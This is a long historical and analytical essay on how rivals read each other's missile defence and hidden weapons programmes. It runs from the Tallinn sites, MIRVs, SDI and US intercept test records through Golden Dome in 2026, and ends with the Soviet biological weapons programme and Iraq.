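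### How much did Tallinn explain multiple warheads?

In November 1964, four months after the first photographs of the Tallinn sites, the Pentagon decided to develop multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) for its next missiles. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and sends each to a separate target. Manteuffel argues that the Tallinn sites were the decisive factor behind the programme.

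MIRVs could overcome a missile defence by exhausting it. If 100 interceptors guard a city and each can destroy one warhead, an attacker who sends 150 warheads gets at least 50 through. Decoys cost less, but a defender with good enough radar might be able to identify and ignore them. The Moscow system was too small to require MIRVs, since the Soviets planned 128 launchers and built 64. But they eventually built the Tallinn system at more than 100 locations with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 launchers. If each launcher could have stopped a warhead, the Soviets would have had more interceptors than the 1,656 land-based and submarine missiles that McNamara listed in 1967.

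But the idea of putting several warheads on one missile predated the photographs. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told the Senate in 1968 that planners had found in 1961–62 that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Splitting each missile's payload would let them cover the targets with fewer missiles, and they later realised that it would also defeat a missile defence. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, testified in 1969 that Congress was paying for MIRV research before anyone knew of the Moscow system. Laird wanted to keep MIRVs, so he had reason to deny that they depended on a Soviet programme that a treaty might abolish, but Foster's account gives the same order of events.

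In November 1964 the Navy received instructions to seek greater accuracy as well as MIRVs. Accuracy helps to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, but does little to exhaust a defence. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later told Congress that ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields as a single ten-megaton warhead, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, McNamara also wanted MIRVs because they let him refuse the many additional ICBMs the military sought while still covering more targets.

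McNamara took the danger of a Soviet missile defence seriously, and he prepared for one much larger than the sites that satellites had found. Late in 1966 he told Johnson that the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would have some kind of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s. In one calculation he assumed 7,200 interceptors by fiscal 1974, as well as accurate Soviet MIRVs, though he acknowledged that the latest intelligence projected neither threat on that scale. In another memorandum he judged that the missile force he had already programmed, with its decoys and other aids to penetration, could still inflict enough damage even if the disputed sites were an effective missile defence.

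The Tallinn sites probably explain part of the timing of MIRVs and much of the argument officials made for them, but not where the idea came from or why the services wanted accurate warheads. The weapons scientist Herbert York went further, arguing in 1972 that so many lines of research led towards MIRVs that stopping any one would have made little difference. *The Origin of MIRV* objects that officials explicitly asked for these weapons and could have declined to deploy them. Whatever their original reason, officials did not reconsider when the intelligence improved. By the time the United States flew its first MIRV tests in August 1968, most of the agencies had decided that the Tallinn system was meant to defend against aircraft. The United States still deployed the first Minuteman III missiles in 1970.

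### Limiting what satellites could see

McNamara also doubted that the United States should build its own missile defence. In his 1966 memorandum, he estimated that a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s could kill about 100 million Americans. A nationwide defence with extra protection for 25 cities might reduce that to 15 million if the Soviets did nothing, but the figure would rise back to 90 million if they added 200 mobile missiles. He was virtually certain that the Soviets would respond, and asked Johnson to authorise talks on limiting missile defences.

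The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to any agreement that relied only on American intelligence for verification, and cited the Tallinn dispute as evidence. Their objection was reasonable, because a treaty banning "missile defences" would have been of little use if the agencies could not agree on how to identify one. But satellites could find a known type of system well before it was ready. In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, Helms (1966) was confident of detecting another system like Moscow's perhaps two or three years before it became operational.

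The 1972 ABM Treaty concentrated on things satellites could see. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The treaty also restricted large radars, which take years to build, so a country building a nationwide defence would have to start them first. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be exposed to attack and poorly placed to guide interceptors inland. With a few exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar whose average power in watts times its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million.

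The ABM Treaty forbade giving air defences such as the Tallinn Line the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode". This shifted the argument from what a system could do to what its owner had tested it against, which the other side had some chance of observing. The treaty also banned developing or testing missile defences based in space, in the air or at sea.

The superpowers could still disagree about what a visible installation was for. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Its location and direction suggested that it was an early-warning radar, which the treaty prohibited at that site. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

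Limits on missile defences removed one of the main justifications for MIRVs, but neither government gave up the weapons. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled American officials arguing that the Soviets would never accept a ban on MIRVs, because the United States had already tested them and the Soviet Union had not.

### Reagan's programme and the Homing Overlay tests

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers and other weapons in space, and critics called it Star Wars. On the morning of Reagan's speech, Pentagon officials had told a Senate committee that such technology was a long way off and held little promise, according to a comment quoted in *The Origin of MIRV*.

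Soviet leaders accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. The accusation was reasonable even if the defence worked badly. A defence that could stop 200 warheads would make little difference against an attack by 2,000, but if an American first strike had left the Soviets with only 250, just 50 would get through. A weak defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, which is bad for crisis stability. American intelligence made the same argument about Soviet missile defences.

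The Army was already testing an interceptor in its Homing Overlay Experiment. A target missile flew from California out over the Pacific, where the interceptor used an infrared sensor to find it and tried to destroy it by collision, without an explosive warhead. The first three attempts, in 1983, missed, but the fourth, in June 1984, hit the target.

In August 1993 a newspaper reported that, according to former Reagan administration officials, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger had approved a plan to mislead Moscow about the programme (Los Angeles Times, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*). Scientists on the project said that the Army had rigged the fourth test so that Congress would keep funding it. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny his role.

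The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated both allegations. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (GAO, 1994) confirmed that there was a plan to deceive the Soviet Union in the first two tests and influence arms control talks. If the interceptor narrowly missed the target, a charge on the target was to explode so that Soviet sensors would record a hit. The plan did not affect the outcome of either test. The GAO also examined whether the interceptor in the fourth test struck its target and whether it had an undisclosed guidance system, and found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about that test.

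The investigation found evidence of a plan to deceive Moscow but contradicts the allegation about the fourth test. A faked success convincing enough to fool Soviet analysts would also have been news in Washington, and any member of Congress who had not been told of the plan would have believed it. Officials could also mislead without faking a test. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, an earlier review of seven SDI flight tests, concluded that the programme's managers had inaccurately described some of the results of four.

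### How the Soviet view changed

The best evidence of Soviet thinking comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses these papers to trace Soviet decisions from 1983 onwards. The Homing Overlay tests play no part in that account, so there is little reason to think the deception plan would have changed much even if it had worked.

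At first SDI had little effect on Soviet weapons. The Soviet government's Military Industrial Commission met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, but devoted none of those meetings to Reagan's proposal. Soviet engineers could draw on their own experience, since they had abandoned a large laser project for missile defence in 1978 because it did not perform well enough. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet government reacted more quickly to visible hardware. In November 1984 the United States carried out the second test of an air-launched anti-satellite missile, and two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, called Kontakt.

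The Soviet defence industry nevertheless used SDI to ask for more projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large groups of them, one for ground-based defences and the other for space-based and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multi-layered missile defence, but the decision did not commit anyone to deploying one. Velikhov's scepticism had not prevented the approval. Podvig explains that the political and military leaders who feared a new race in missile defences had no alternative plan to offer.

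By 1987 the Soviet Union had plans for countering the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when President Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the meeting, the Soviet leadership asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defence. Engineers proposed missiles that would finish burning their engines sooner, rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot, or carry decoys and gliding warheads. One design gave the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face many targets early in the flight. Other projects would attack the American satellites directly. Most of the projects used proven technology and cost relatively little.

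Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had begun to worry about how their own tests would look. Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites, had been in development since 1976, and in 1985 the government ordered a mock-up for launch as early as 1986. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments on board that resembled weapons tests, including one to release and track targets. The launch went ahead that May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September work on its successor had stopped. The same year Moscow dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

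### Did Star Wars bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Admirers of Reagan's policy argue that SDI forced the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford, which led its leaders to make concessions and eventually give up. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, takes the milder view that the programme played some role in the Soviet collapse. The United States had spent more than $30 billion on SDI by the end of fiscal 1993, according to GAO.

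Podvig finds no sign that the Soviet response to SDI measurably strained the economy. The most expensive items in the 1985 package, such as the Moscow missile defence and the Energiya-Buran rocket and shuttle, began long before Reagan's speech. Most of the others never got beyond paper studies. Soviet officials did not seriously discuss moving money from weapons to civilian needs until about 1988, after they had made their main decisions on SDI. Evidence about which projects were new and how far they went is less direct than full budgets would be. It is still strong evidence against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, because a ruinous new arms race should have left traces of large new projects.

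The evidence is less decisive about whether Soviet leaders feared SDI. Gorbachev made it a central issue at two summits, and a government can worry about falling behind without spending much. But this concern does not seem to have produced the Soviet concessions. Podvig found no indication that Moscow considered trading its strategic missiles for limits on SDI, and concludes that the programme delayed disarmament and strengthened Soviet hardliners. SDI also did not discourage the Soviets from investing in ballistic missiles, and they looked for ways to make the missiles better at penetrating defences.

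Soviet studies could establish that lasers in space were many years away and that cheap countermeasures would probably work, but not whether a later American government would leave the ABM Treaty and build something else. The Soviets therefore kept many of the countermeasures as plans in case that happened. They flew a gliding warhead twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004, two years after the United States withdrew from the treaty, and presented it as part of its response to the new American defences.

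## American missile defence tests since 1999 and Golden Dome

The American defence that Russia said it was responding to in 2004 was far more modest than the one Reagan had proposed. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is designed to stop a few warheads as they coast through space towards the United States. Each interceptor is a rocket, launched from a silo, that releases a kill vehicle, a small guided craft that finds the warhead and destroys it by colliding with it. The system has 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) explains that the number is small because Washington wanted protection from states such as North Korea and Iran, not from Russia or China.

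The Pentagon has tested its missile defence system over the Pacific since October 1999, announced the results and let auditors criticise them. Few weapons programmes are so easy to observe, but China and Russia have treated this one for two decades as a threat to their ability to retaliate.

### What a rival learns from a flight test

A rival usually learns of a test in advance because the United States has to warn ships and aircraft away from areas where rocket stages and debris may fall. The warnings give a time window and the boundaries of each danger area, and an analyst can estimate the flight path by connecting these areas. The advance notice also gives the rival time to send a ship with radars and radio receivers to observe the test.

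During a test, satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust show when the target and the interceptor lift off and how long their engines burn. In March 2019 the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors from Vandenberg at a single target launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Wasserbly reported in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* that the interceptors took off about 50 seconds apart, an interval that a rival with such satellites could have measured for itself. Radar on a nearby ship can follow the objects in space and show whether the target broke up. The ship may also pick up telemetry, though encryption can make it unreadable.

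In June 2025 the Missile Defense Agency tested a new radar in Alaska against a target that imitated an ICBM. In its release, *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, the agency named the radar and the command network and said that initial indications were good, but it kept the telemetry for its own engineers. Janes reported that the air-launched target flew more than 2,000 km off Alaska's southern coast. The system only simulated an intercept. Rivals have some reason to check such announcements, since the Army planned to fake a hit for Soviet sensors in 1983.

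Budget documents and audits come out later and often reveal more. A public congressional audit in 2019 showed that 20 of the 44 interceptors carried the oldest type of kill vehicle, 16 a later one and eight the newest. Another audit found that the agency had not completed its planned tests for 2022, "consistent with prior years", Airforce Technology reported. The most useful document for a foreign planner may be the annual assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)* says the homeland system can stop only a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. It warns that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the agency can develop targets that imitate them, and that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against cyber-attack in realistic conditions.

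### Counting the hits

Even the success rate is open to dispute. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives the homeland system 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts, but it also lists eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. The figures add up if the agency counted both interceptors in the 2019 test as hits and left out of the 19 attempts one failure in a test where an intercept was not the objective.

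It did count another test of that kind, in September 2006, as a success. The interceptor struck its target a glancing blow without destroying it, and the Pentagon's chief tester scored the result "a hit, but not a kill". *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the programme, counts the test as a failure.

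The most recent publicly reported intercept was in December 2023, when an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range target that a C-17 transport plane had released over the Pacific, according to Janes. The table adds this hit to the earlier record. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of four interceptors would hit, which depends heavily on the assumption that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently of the others.

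| Counting rule | Hits and attempts | One interceptor | Four interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per test | 12 of 20 | 60% | 97% |
| Same, with the glancing blow as a failure | 11 of 20 | 55% | 96% |
| The agency's apparent method | 13 of 20 | 65% | 98% |
| Tests since 2014 only | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

A rival also has to decide how much weight to give the older tests. The first ten, up to February 2005, used prototypes, and half the tests failed. All ten were run from Kwajalein, where the early-warning radars that would guide a real intercept were over the horizon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016). A planner could reasonably ignore them and count only the four straight successes since 2014, but those prove little, because an interceptor with an even chance of hitting would produce four straight hits one time in 16.

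### What the tests leave out

The largest gap concerns decoys. Space has no air resistance, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the kill vehicle has to tell them apart. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, concludes that no missile defence yet developed has proved effective against realistic ICBM threats. The panel expects American systems' capabilities to remain low for 15 years, even against North Korea.

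More openness would not fully show how well the defence works, because the Pentagon itself lacks some of the evidence. The Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a digital simulation of the entire system in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E considers a full assessment of the system's effectiveness impossible without one. A foreign government that stole the classified test reports would still have to estimate how the defence would perform against that government's decoys, although it would have the advantage over the Americans of knowing what those decoys are.

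A test also does not show how many interceptors commanders would fire at each warhead, or how many the United States will eventually build. The agency plans to deliver the Next Generation Interceptor in 2030. The agency's director, Collins (2026), told Congress in April that each one will carry several kill vehicles and be able to attack several objects. The current contract covers 20, but the factory could make more. A rival whose own missiles will take ten years to build has to consider the defence of the late 2030s, which a flight test cannot show.

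### Eleven warheads or forty-four

Outside analysts often assume that American commanders would fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, in which case the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads. A cautious rival might instead assume that each interceptor is nearly perfect and that commanders would fire only one at each warhead, so the same force could stop 44. To get ten warheads through, a rival would need 21 on the first assumption and 54 on the second. The public test record does not rule out either assumption.

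The case for firing four interceptors at each warhead assumes that each interceptor hits with the same probability *p* and that one miss does not make another more likely. The chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 60% and four interceptors, this is about 97%, and the chance of stopping all 11 warheads is about 75% (0.974^11).

Assuming that misses are independent favours the defence, because the interceptors share parts, software and radar data, and a decoy that fools the first kill vehicle will probably fool the next three. If there were a 10% chance of a shared fault that made every shot miss, the chance of stopping a warhead with four interceptors would fall from 97% to 88%, and no number of extra shots could raise it above 90%. The test record gives some grounds for this worry, since the agency attributes three of the eight failures,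 in 2000, 2002 and 2013, to the same problem, that the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster.

Whether American defences can engage 11 warheads or 44 hardly matters to Russia, which has roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. It mattered more to China, which had about 100 ICBMs by the Pentagon's 2020 estimate. If an American first strike had destroyed four-fifths of them, China would have had 20 left. With one warhead on each, at least nine would have got past a defence that could engage 11, and perhaps none past a defence that could engage 44. In the second case, China would have had no reliable way to retaliate from land.

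### The destroyer test of November 2020

On 16 November 2020, the destroyer USS John Finn, sailing northeast of Hawaii, launched an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor that hit a target imitating an ICBM. The United States and Japan had developed the missile to stop shorter-range weapons, and it had failed in two earlier tests.

One successful test did not show that ships could defend the American mainland, because they would have to be in the right place when an attack came and have good tracking data from other sensors. But the US Navy has dozens of destroyers and cruisers that can launch SM-3 missiles, and satellites cannot show which missiles are inside a ship's closed launch tubes. If, hypothetically, ten destroyers carried eight of these interceptors each, a worst-case planner would have to raise the upper estimate from 44 interceptors to 124.

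American policy did little to narrow the estimate. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack the defence should be able to stop. In 2020 the Missile Defense Agency proposed using ships as a second layer behind the silo-based interceptors. The Biden administration did not mention the idea in its 2022 missile defence review, but a later president could still revive it.

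### Keeping the test schedule secret

By the time of the destroyer test, the Pentagon had stopped saying in advance what it planned to test. Its yearly budget request used to list upcoming flight tests with their dates and objectives. *DOD Classifies Missile Defense Flight Test Plans* (Aftergood, 2018) reported that the request published in February 2018 left them out. Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, who then ran the Missile Defense Agency, cited "the need to safeguard critical defense information" and said the agency would disclose only what safety notices required. The agency did not explain why information it had published for years had become dangerous to publish. In 2002, it had also announced that it would stop giving the public details of its intercept tests (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2002).

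Secrecy is reasonable because a list of test objectives several years ahead shows which weaknesses the engineers are trying to fix and when they expect to succeed. A rival could use it to design countermeasures in time, or to have the right sensors nearby for a test. Secrecy does little to prevent the second use, because the safety notices still reveal the time and place shortly before the launch.

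Aftergood objects that the change also made it harder for Congress and independent experts to follow the programme. Outsiders could still track some of it. In early 2020, *GMD Testing Update* (2020), a post on the blog Mostly Missile Defense, set out a schedule and predicted that the homeland system might go almost six years without an intercept test, because the agency had no apparent plans to test its existing interceptors again. The agency tested one in December 2023, after a gap of less than five years.

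Secrecy about the test schedule can also mislead a rival. A Chinese analyst who noticed a pause in American tests could take it as a sign of trouble or of readiness, as American analysts did with the Soviet pause of 1958–59. A published test plan would help explain the pause. The agency could have published a rough calendar while keeping sensitive objectives secret, and an enemy would probably have gained little from it.

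### How Russia and China read the programme

In a speech in March 2018, President Putin presented the Sarmat heavy missile, the Avangard gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The weapons fit that explanation, since a glider can manoeuvre around interceptors and an underwater drone avoids them entirely. But Soviet engineers had started work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, and Russia's existing missiles could already overwhelm America's 44 interceptors many times over. A more plausible motive is fear of the defences the United States might build next. The explanation also lets Moscow present expensive new weapons as defensive.

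Chinese officials object to missile defence in more general terms and rarely link it to a specific weapon. Their sharpest protest came in 2016–17, when the United States placed a THAAD battery, a defence against shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. Beijing worried that the battery's radar might track Chinese missiles early in flight and help the US homeland defence system separate warheads from decoys. The battery's interceptors could not stop Chinese ICBMs headed for the United States.

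In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020), Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, found that American and Chinese experts disagree about both the purpose of the American system and its potential. American experts tend to point to the small number of interceptors and the threat from North Korea. Chinese experts doubt that North Korea explains so large an effort, and worry about how fast the system could grow once the radars and networks are in place. Zhao warned that the disagreement could contribute to a nuclear arms race, with China adding missiles and better ways of getting through a defence.

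China's nuclear forces have since grown quickly. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in its northern deserts. The American Physical Society argues that missile defences give China and Russia an incentive to deploy more ICBMs and new kinds of weapon, as insurance against a future American breakthrough.

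The timing offers only weak support for this explanation. The American homeland force reached 44 interceptors in November 2017 and has not grown since, while China's arsenal roughly tripled. The destroyer test cannot explain the silos, because work on the first field began in early 2020, months before the test. Beijing may have been reacting to American plans rather than to deployed interceptors, but this is hard to test. Nobody knows how large the future defence will be, so fear of it could explain almost any number of Chinese missiles.

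The types of weapon China has chosen are better evidence of whether it is responding to missile defence. In the summer of 2021 it tested a glider that travelled most of the way around the world before descending. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, away from the interceptors in Alaska and the north-facing radars, and is hard to explain except as a response to missile defence. Fear of an American first strike better explains China's silos, which give an attacker more targets to destroy and let China launch quickly on warning but do not help its missiles get past interceptors.

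A larger force would also make the United States more hesitant to intervene in a war over Taiwan, and it would suit a leadership that wants China to rank as America's equal. Chinese strategists also fear that AI will help the United States find their mobile missiles. The size of the build-up does not show how much each motive contributes. If China had 400 ICBMs and a first strike destroyed four-fifths of them, the remaining 80 would be enough to beat a defence that could stop 44, but China would want those 80 even if there were no defence. After a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still described the reasons for the expansion as uncertain. Missile defence probably explains much of China's interest in unusual delivery systems and some of the increase in numbers.

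### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious defence, against missiles of every kind "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". This abandoned the assurance that American homeland defences were not aimed at Russia and China. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could destroy missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before they release warheads or decoys. In May Trump announced that the government had chosen a design for the programme, now called Golden Dome. He said the system would cost about $175 billion and be ready before the end of his term.

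The design remains secret. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised its estimated cost to $185 billion over ten years in March 2026. Two months later, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The annual averages are $18.5 billion and $60 billion. Guetlein has said that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the design, but the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The two estimates may be for very different systems, and foreign planners cannot tell which is closer to the one the United States will build.

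Guetlein gave the first public outline of Golden Dome in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing weapons and sensors to stop attacks by rogue states and a "coercive decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will rely on new technologies such as directed energy. The plan is much narrower than Trump's order and ought to reassure rivals a little. But Russia and China are the states best able to attempt a decapitation strike, and neither can check that the programme will stay within this plan.

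The first large Golden Dome tests took place in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that they were meant mainly to check command software and new links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein has called the command system the programme's "secret sauce". A foreign satellite can detect an interceptor launch but not whether software has matched the right sensor to the right weapon. Missile defence is therefore becoming harder to judge from outside, even though tests will become more frequent. Collins told Congress that the Missile Defense Agency wants to hold them at least every quarter.

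The space interceptors have so far been tested only on the ground, and flight tests will begin in 2027. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed a first round of trials, which involved sending sensor data to interceptors and running their engines. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported this in Chinese the next day under the headline *美国“金穹”反导系统首次测试成功* (2026), or "US Golden Dome missile defence system's first test succeeds". Readers who saw only the headline would have thought the programme was much further along than it was.

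Outsiders can also use physics to assess the plans. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) examined a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 interceptor satellites of 40 to 80 kg each, using little more than the company's website and a press conference. The kill vehicle alone would weigh about 30 kg without fuel. The interceptor would also need a large rocket to leave its orbit and reach a modern solid-fuel missile within the roughly three minutes of the missile's boost phase. Wright concludes that the proposed satellites would be too light to intercept missiles.

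Russian and Chinese engineers can make the same calculation, which should reassure them about this proposal, but they cannot learn from it what the other companies are designing. They would get more warning once deployment began, because hundreds of launches or satellites are impossible to hide and radars can track every orbit. Wright also describes cheap countermeasures. An attacker could fire many missiles at once from one region, where only a few interceptors would be overhead at any moment, or first shoot down those few with short-range missiles.

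The last countermeasure is bad for crisis stability. A state that expected to need its missiles soon would have a reason to attack the satellites before anyone had launched a nuclear weapon, and the United States could easily take that attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Supporters of space interceptors, including Collins, who made the argument to Congress, reply that the interceptors would always be in place against a missile launched with little or no notice. This argument is strongest when the opponent has few missiles, as North Korea does.

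China and Russia responded to Golden Dome long before there was any hardware to observe. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called it deeply destabilising and accused Washington of turning space into a battlefield. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to give it up. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder at first, calling it a sovereign American matter. But when Putin offered in September to keep to the New START limits for another year, he warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. A month later, Russia announced long-range tests of the nuclear-powered cruise missile and the underwater drone that Putin had presented in his 2018 speech.

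The programme may still shrink, because much of its money for 2027 depended on a special spending bill that the Senate majority leader said in September was unlikely to pass. The programme's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with the previous year's funds, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Rivals can read these budget reports too, but they cannot safely wait for the outcome, because new missiles take as long to build as new defences. The American Physical Society points out that a defence against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to protect a country decisively, but it affects the arms race at once.

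## Soviet biological weapons and Iraq: hidden programmes misjudged in opposite directions

Outside physicists can work out from published figures whether a proposed interceptor is too light to do its job, but they can't assess a biological weapons programme this way, because the bacteria grow in the same steel tanks used to make vaccines. Western governments made two serious mistakes about hidden weapons between 1972 and 2003. They missed most of the Soviet biological programme, the largest in history (a false negative), and they invaded Iraq expecting to find weapons that it had destroyed about 12 years earlier (a false positive).

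### A banned programme with a civilian front

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

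The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. In about 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories. Its official purpose was to make medicines and vaccines, and it did make some, but its main customer was the Defence Ministry, which also had its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that about 60,000 people worked in the whole system and that a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run of less than a year. Both figures depend heavily on Alibek's word, and the second refers to the plant's capacity, not its stockpile.

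### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally among livestock in the region and people can die from eating infected animals. American intelligence agencies already suspected the laboratory and concluded that an accident there was the more likely cause. In March 1980 the US government asked the Soviet Union for an explanation.

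The dispute was over whether the victims had eaten the spores or breathed them in, and American analysts had only second-hand reports of the symptoms. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, came to find the Soviet account plausible. Soviet doctors presented it in person to American scientists in 1988.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk to find out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. The team reported in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Russian pathologists who had secretly kept tissue from the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. By then President Yeltsin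 had admitted that the military was responsible.

The American government was therefore right about the accident, but the accident revealed little about the programme's size. Meselson's team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths. A small laboratory could have held that much, and the treaty allowed small quantities for defensive research.

### What the defectors knew

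In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He explained that the civilian network was a front and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials about the factories and about plans to put biological agents on long-range missiles.

The West had missed most of this partly because, in satellite photographs, a Biopreparat factory looked like any other pharmaceutical plant. The Americans may also have assumed that Moscow shared their view of biological weapons, which they had given up partly because they thought them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. A mistaken accusation probably added to the scepticism about a Soviet programme. In 1981 the United States said that Soviet allies were spraying a fungal poison,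 known as yellow rain, over villages in South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the samples consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings.

Because the West did not know the size of the Soviet programme, it did not build weapons in reply and did little to prepare for an attack. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and the Soviet Union went on to produce the virus as a weapon. Secrecy prevented an arms race, but it left Western populations more vulnerable and gave the Soviet Union no deterrent.

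Some of the people who ran the programme believed that the United States had one too. Alibek wrote that he had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick, and the treaty gave Moscow no way to check. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found the old weapons plants out of use. The American historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested that the FBI had encouraged the belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work. This may have helped the programme's supporters, but there is no good evidence that it was the reason Soviet leaders expanded the programme, and Ovchinnikov's promises are enough to explain their decision.

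Even after Pasechnik's revelations, the United States did not want inspectors to have the right to enter any suspicious laboratory. In 1991 it turned down the chance of a system allowing such inspections, mainly to protect its own biological defence research, according to a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Coe and Vaynman cite this history in the online appendix to their study of arms control.

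### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

The United States had also underestimated Iraq. In November 1990, a few months after the invasion of Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium by several methods and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. The Robb-Silberman commission, an official inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, concluded in *Case Study* (2005) that this surprise influenced American estimates for the next decade.

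In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. Economic sanctions would remain until it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, UNSCOM, inspected the rest. The Arms Control Association notes that the terms put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare everything so that the inspectors could verify it.

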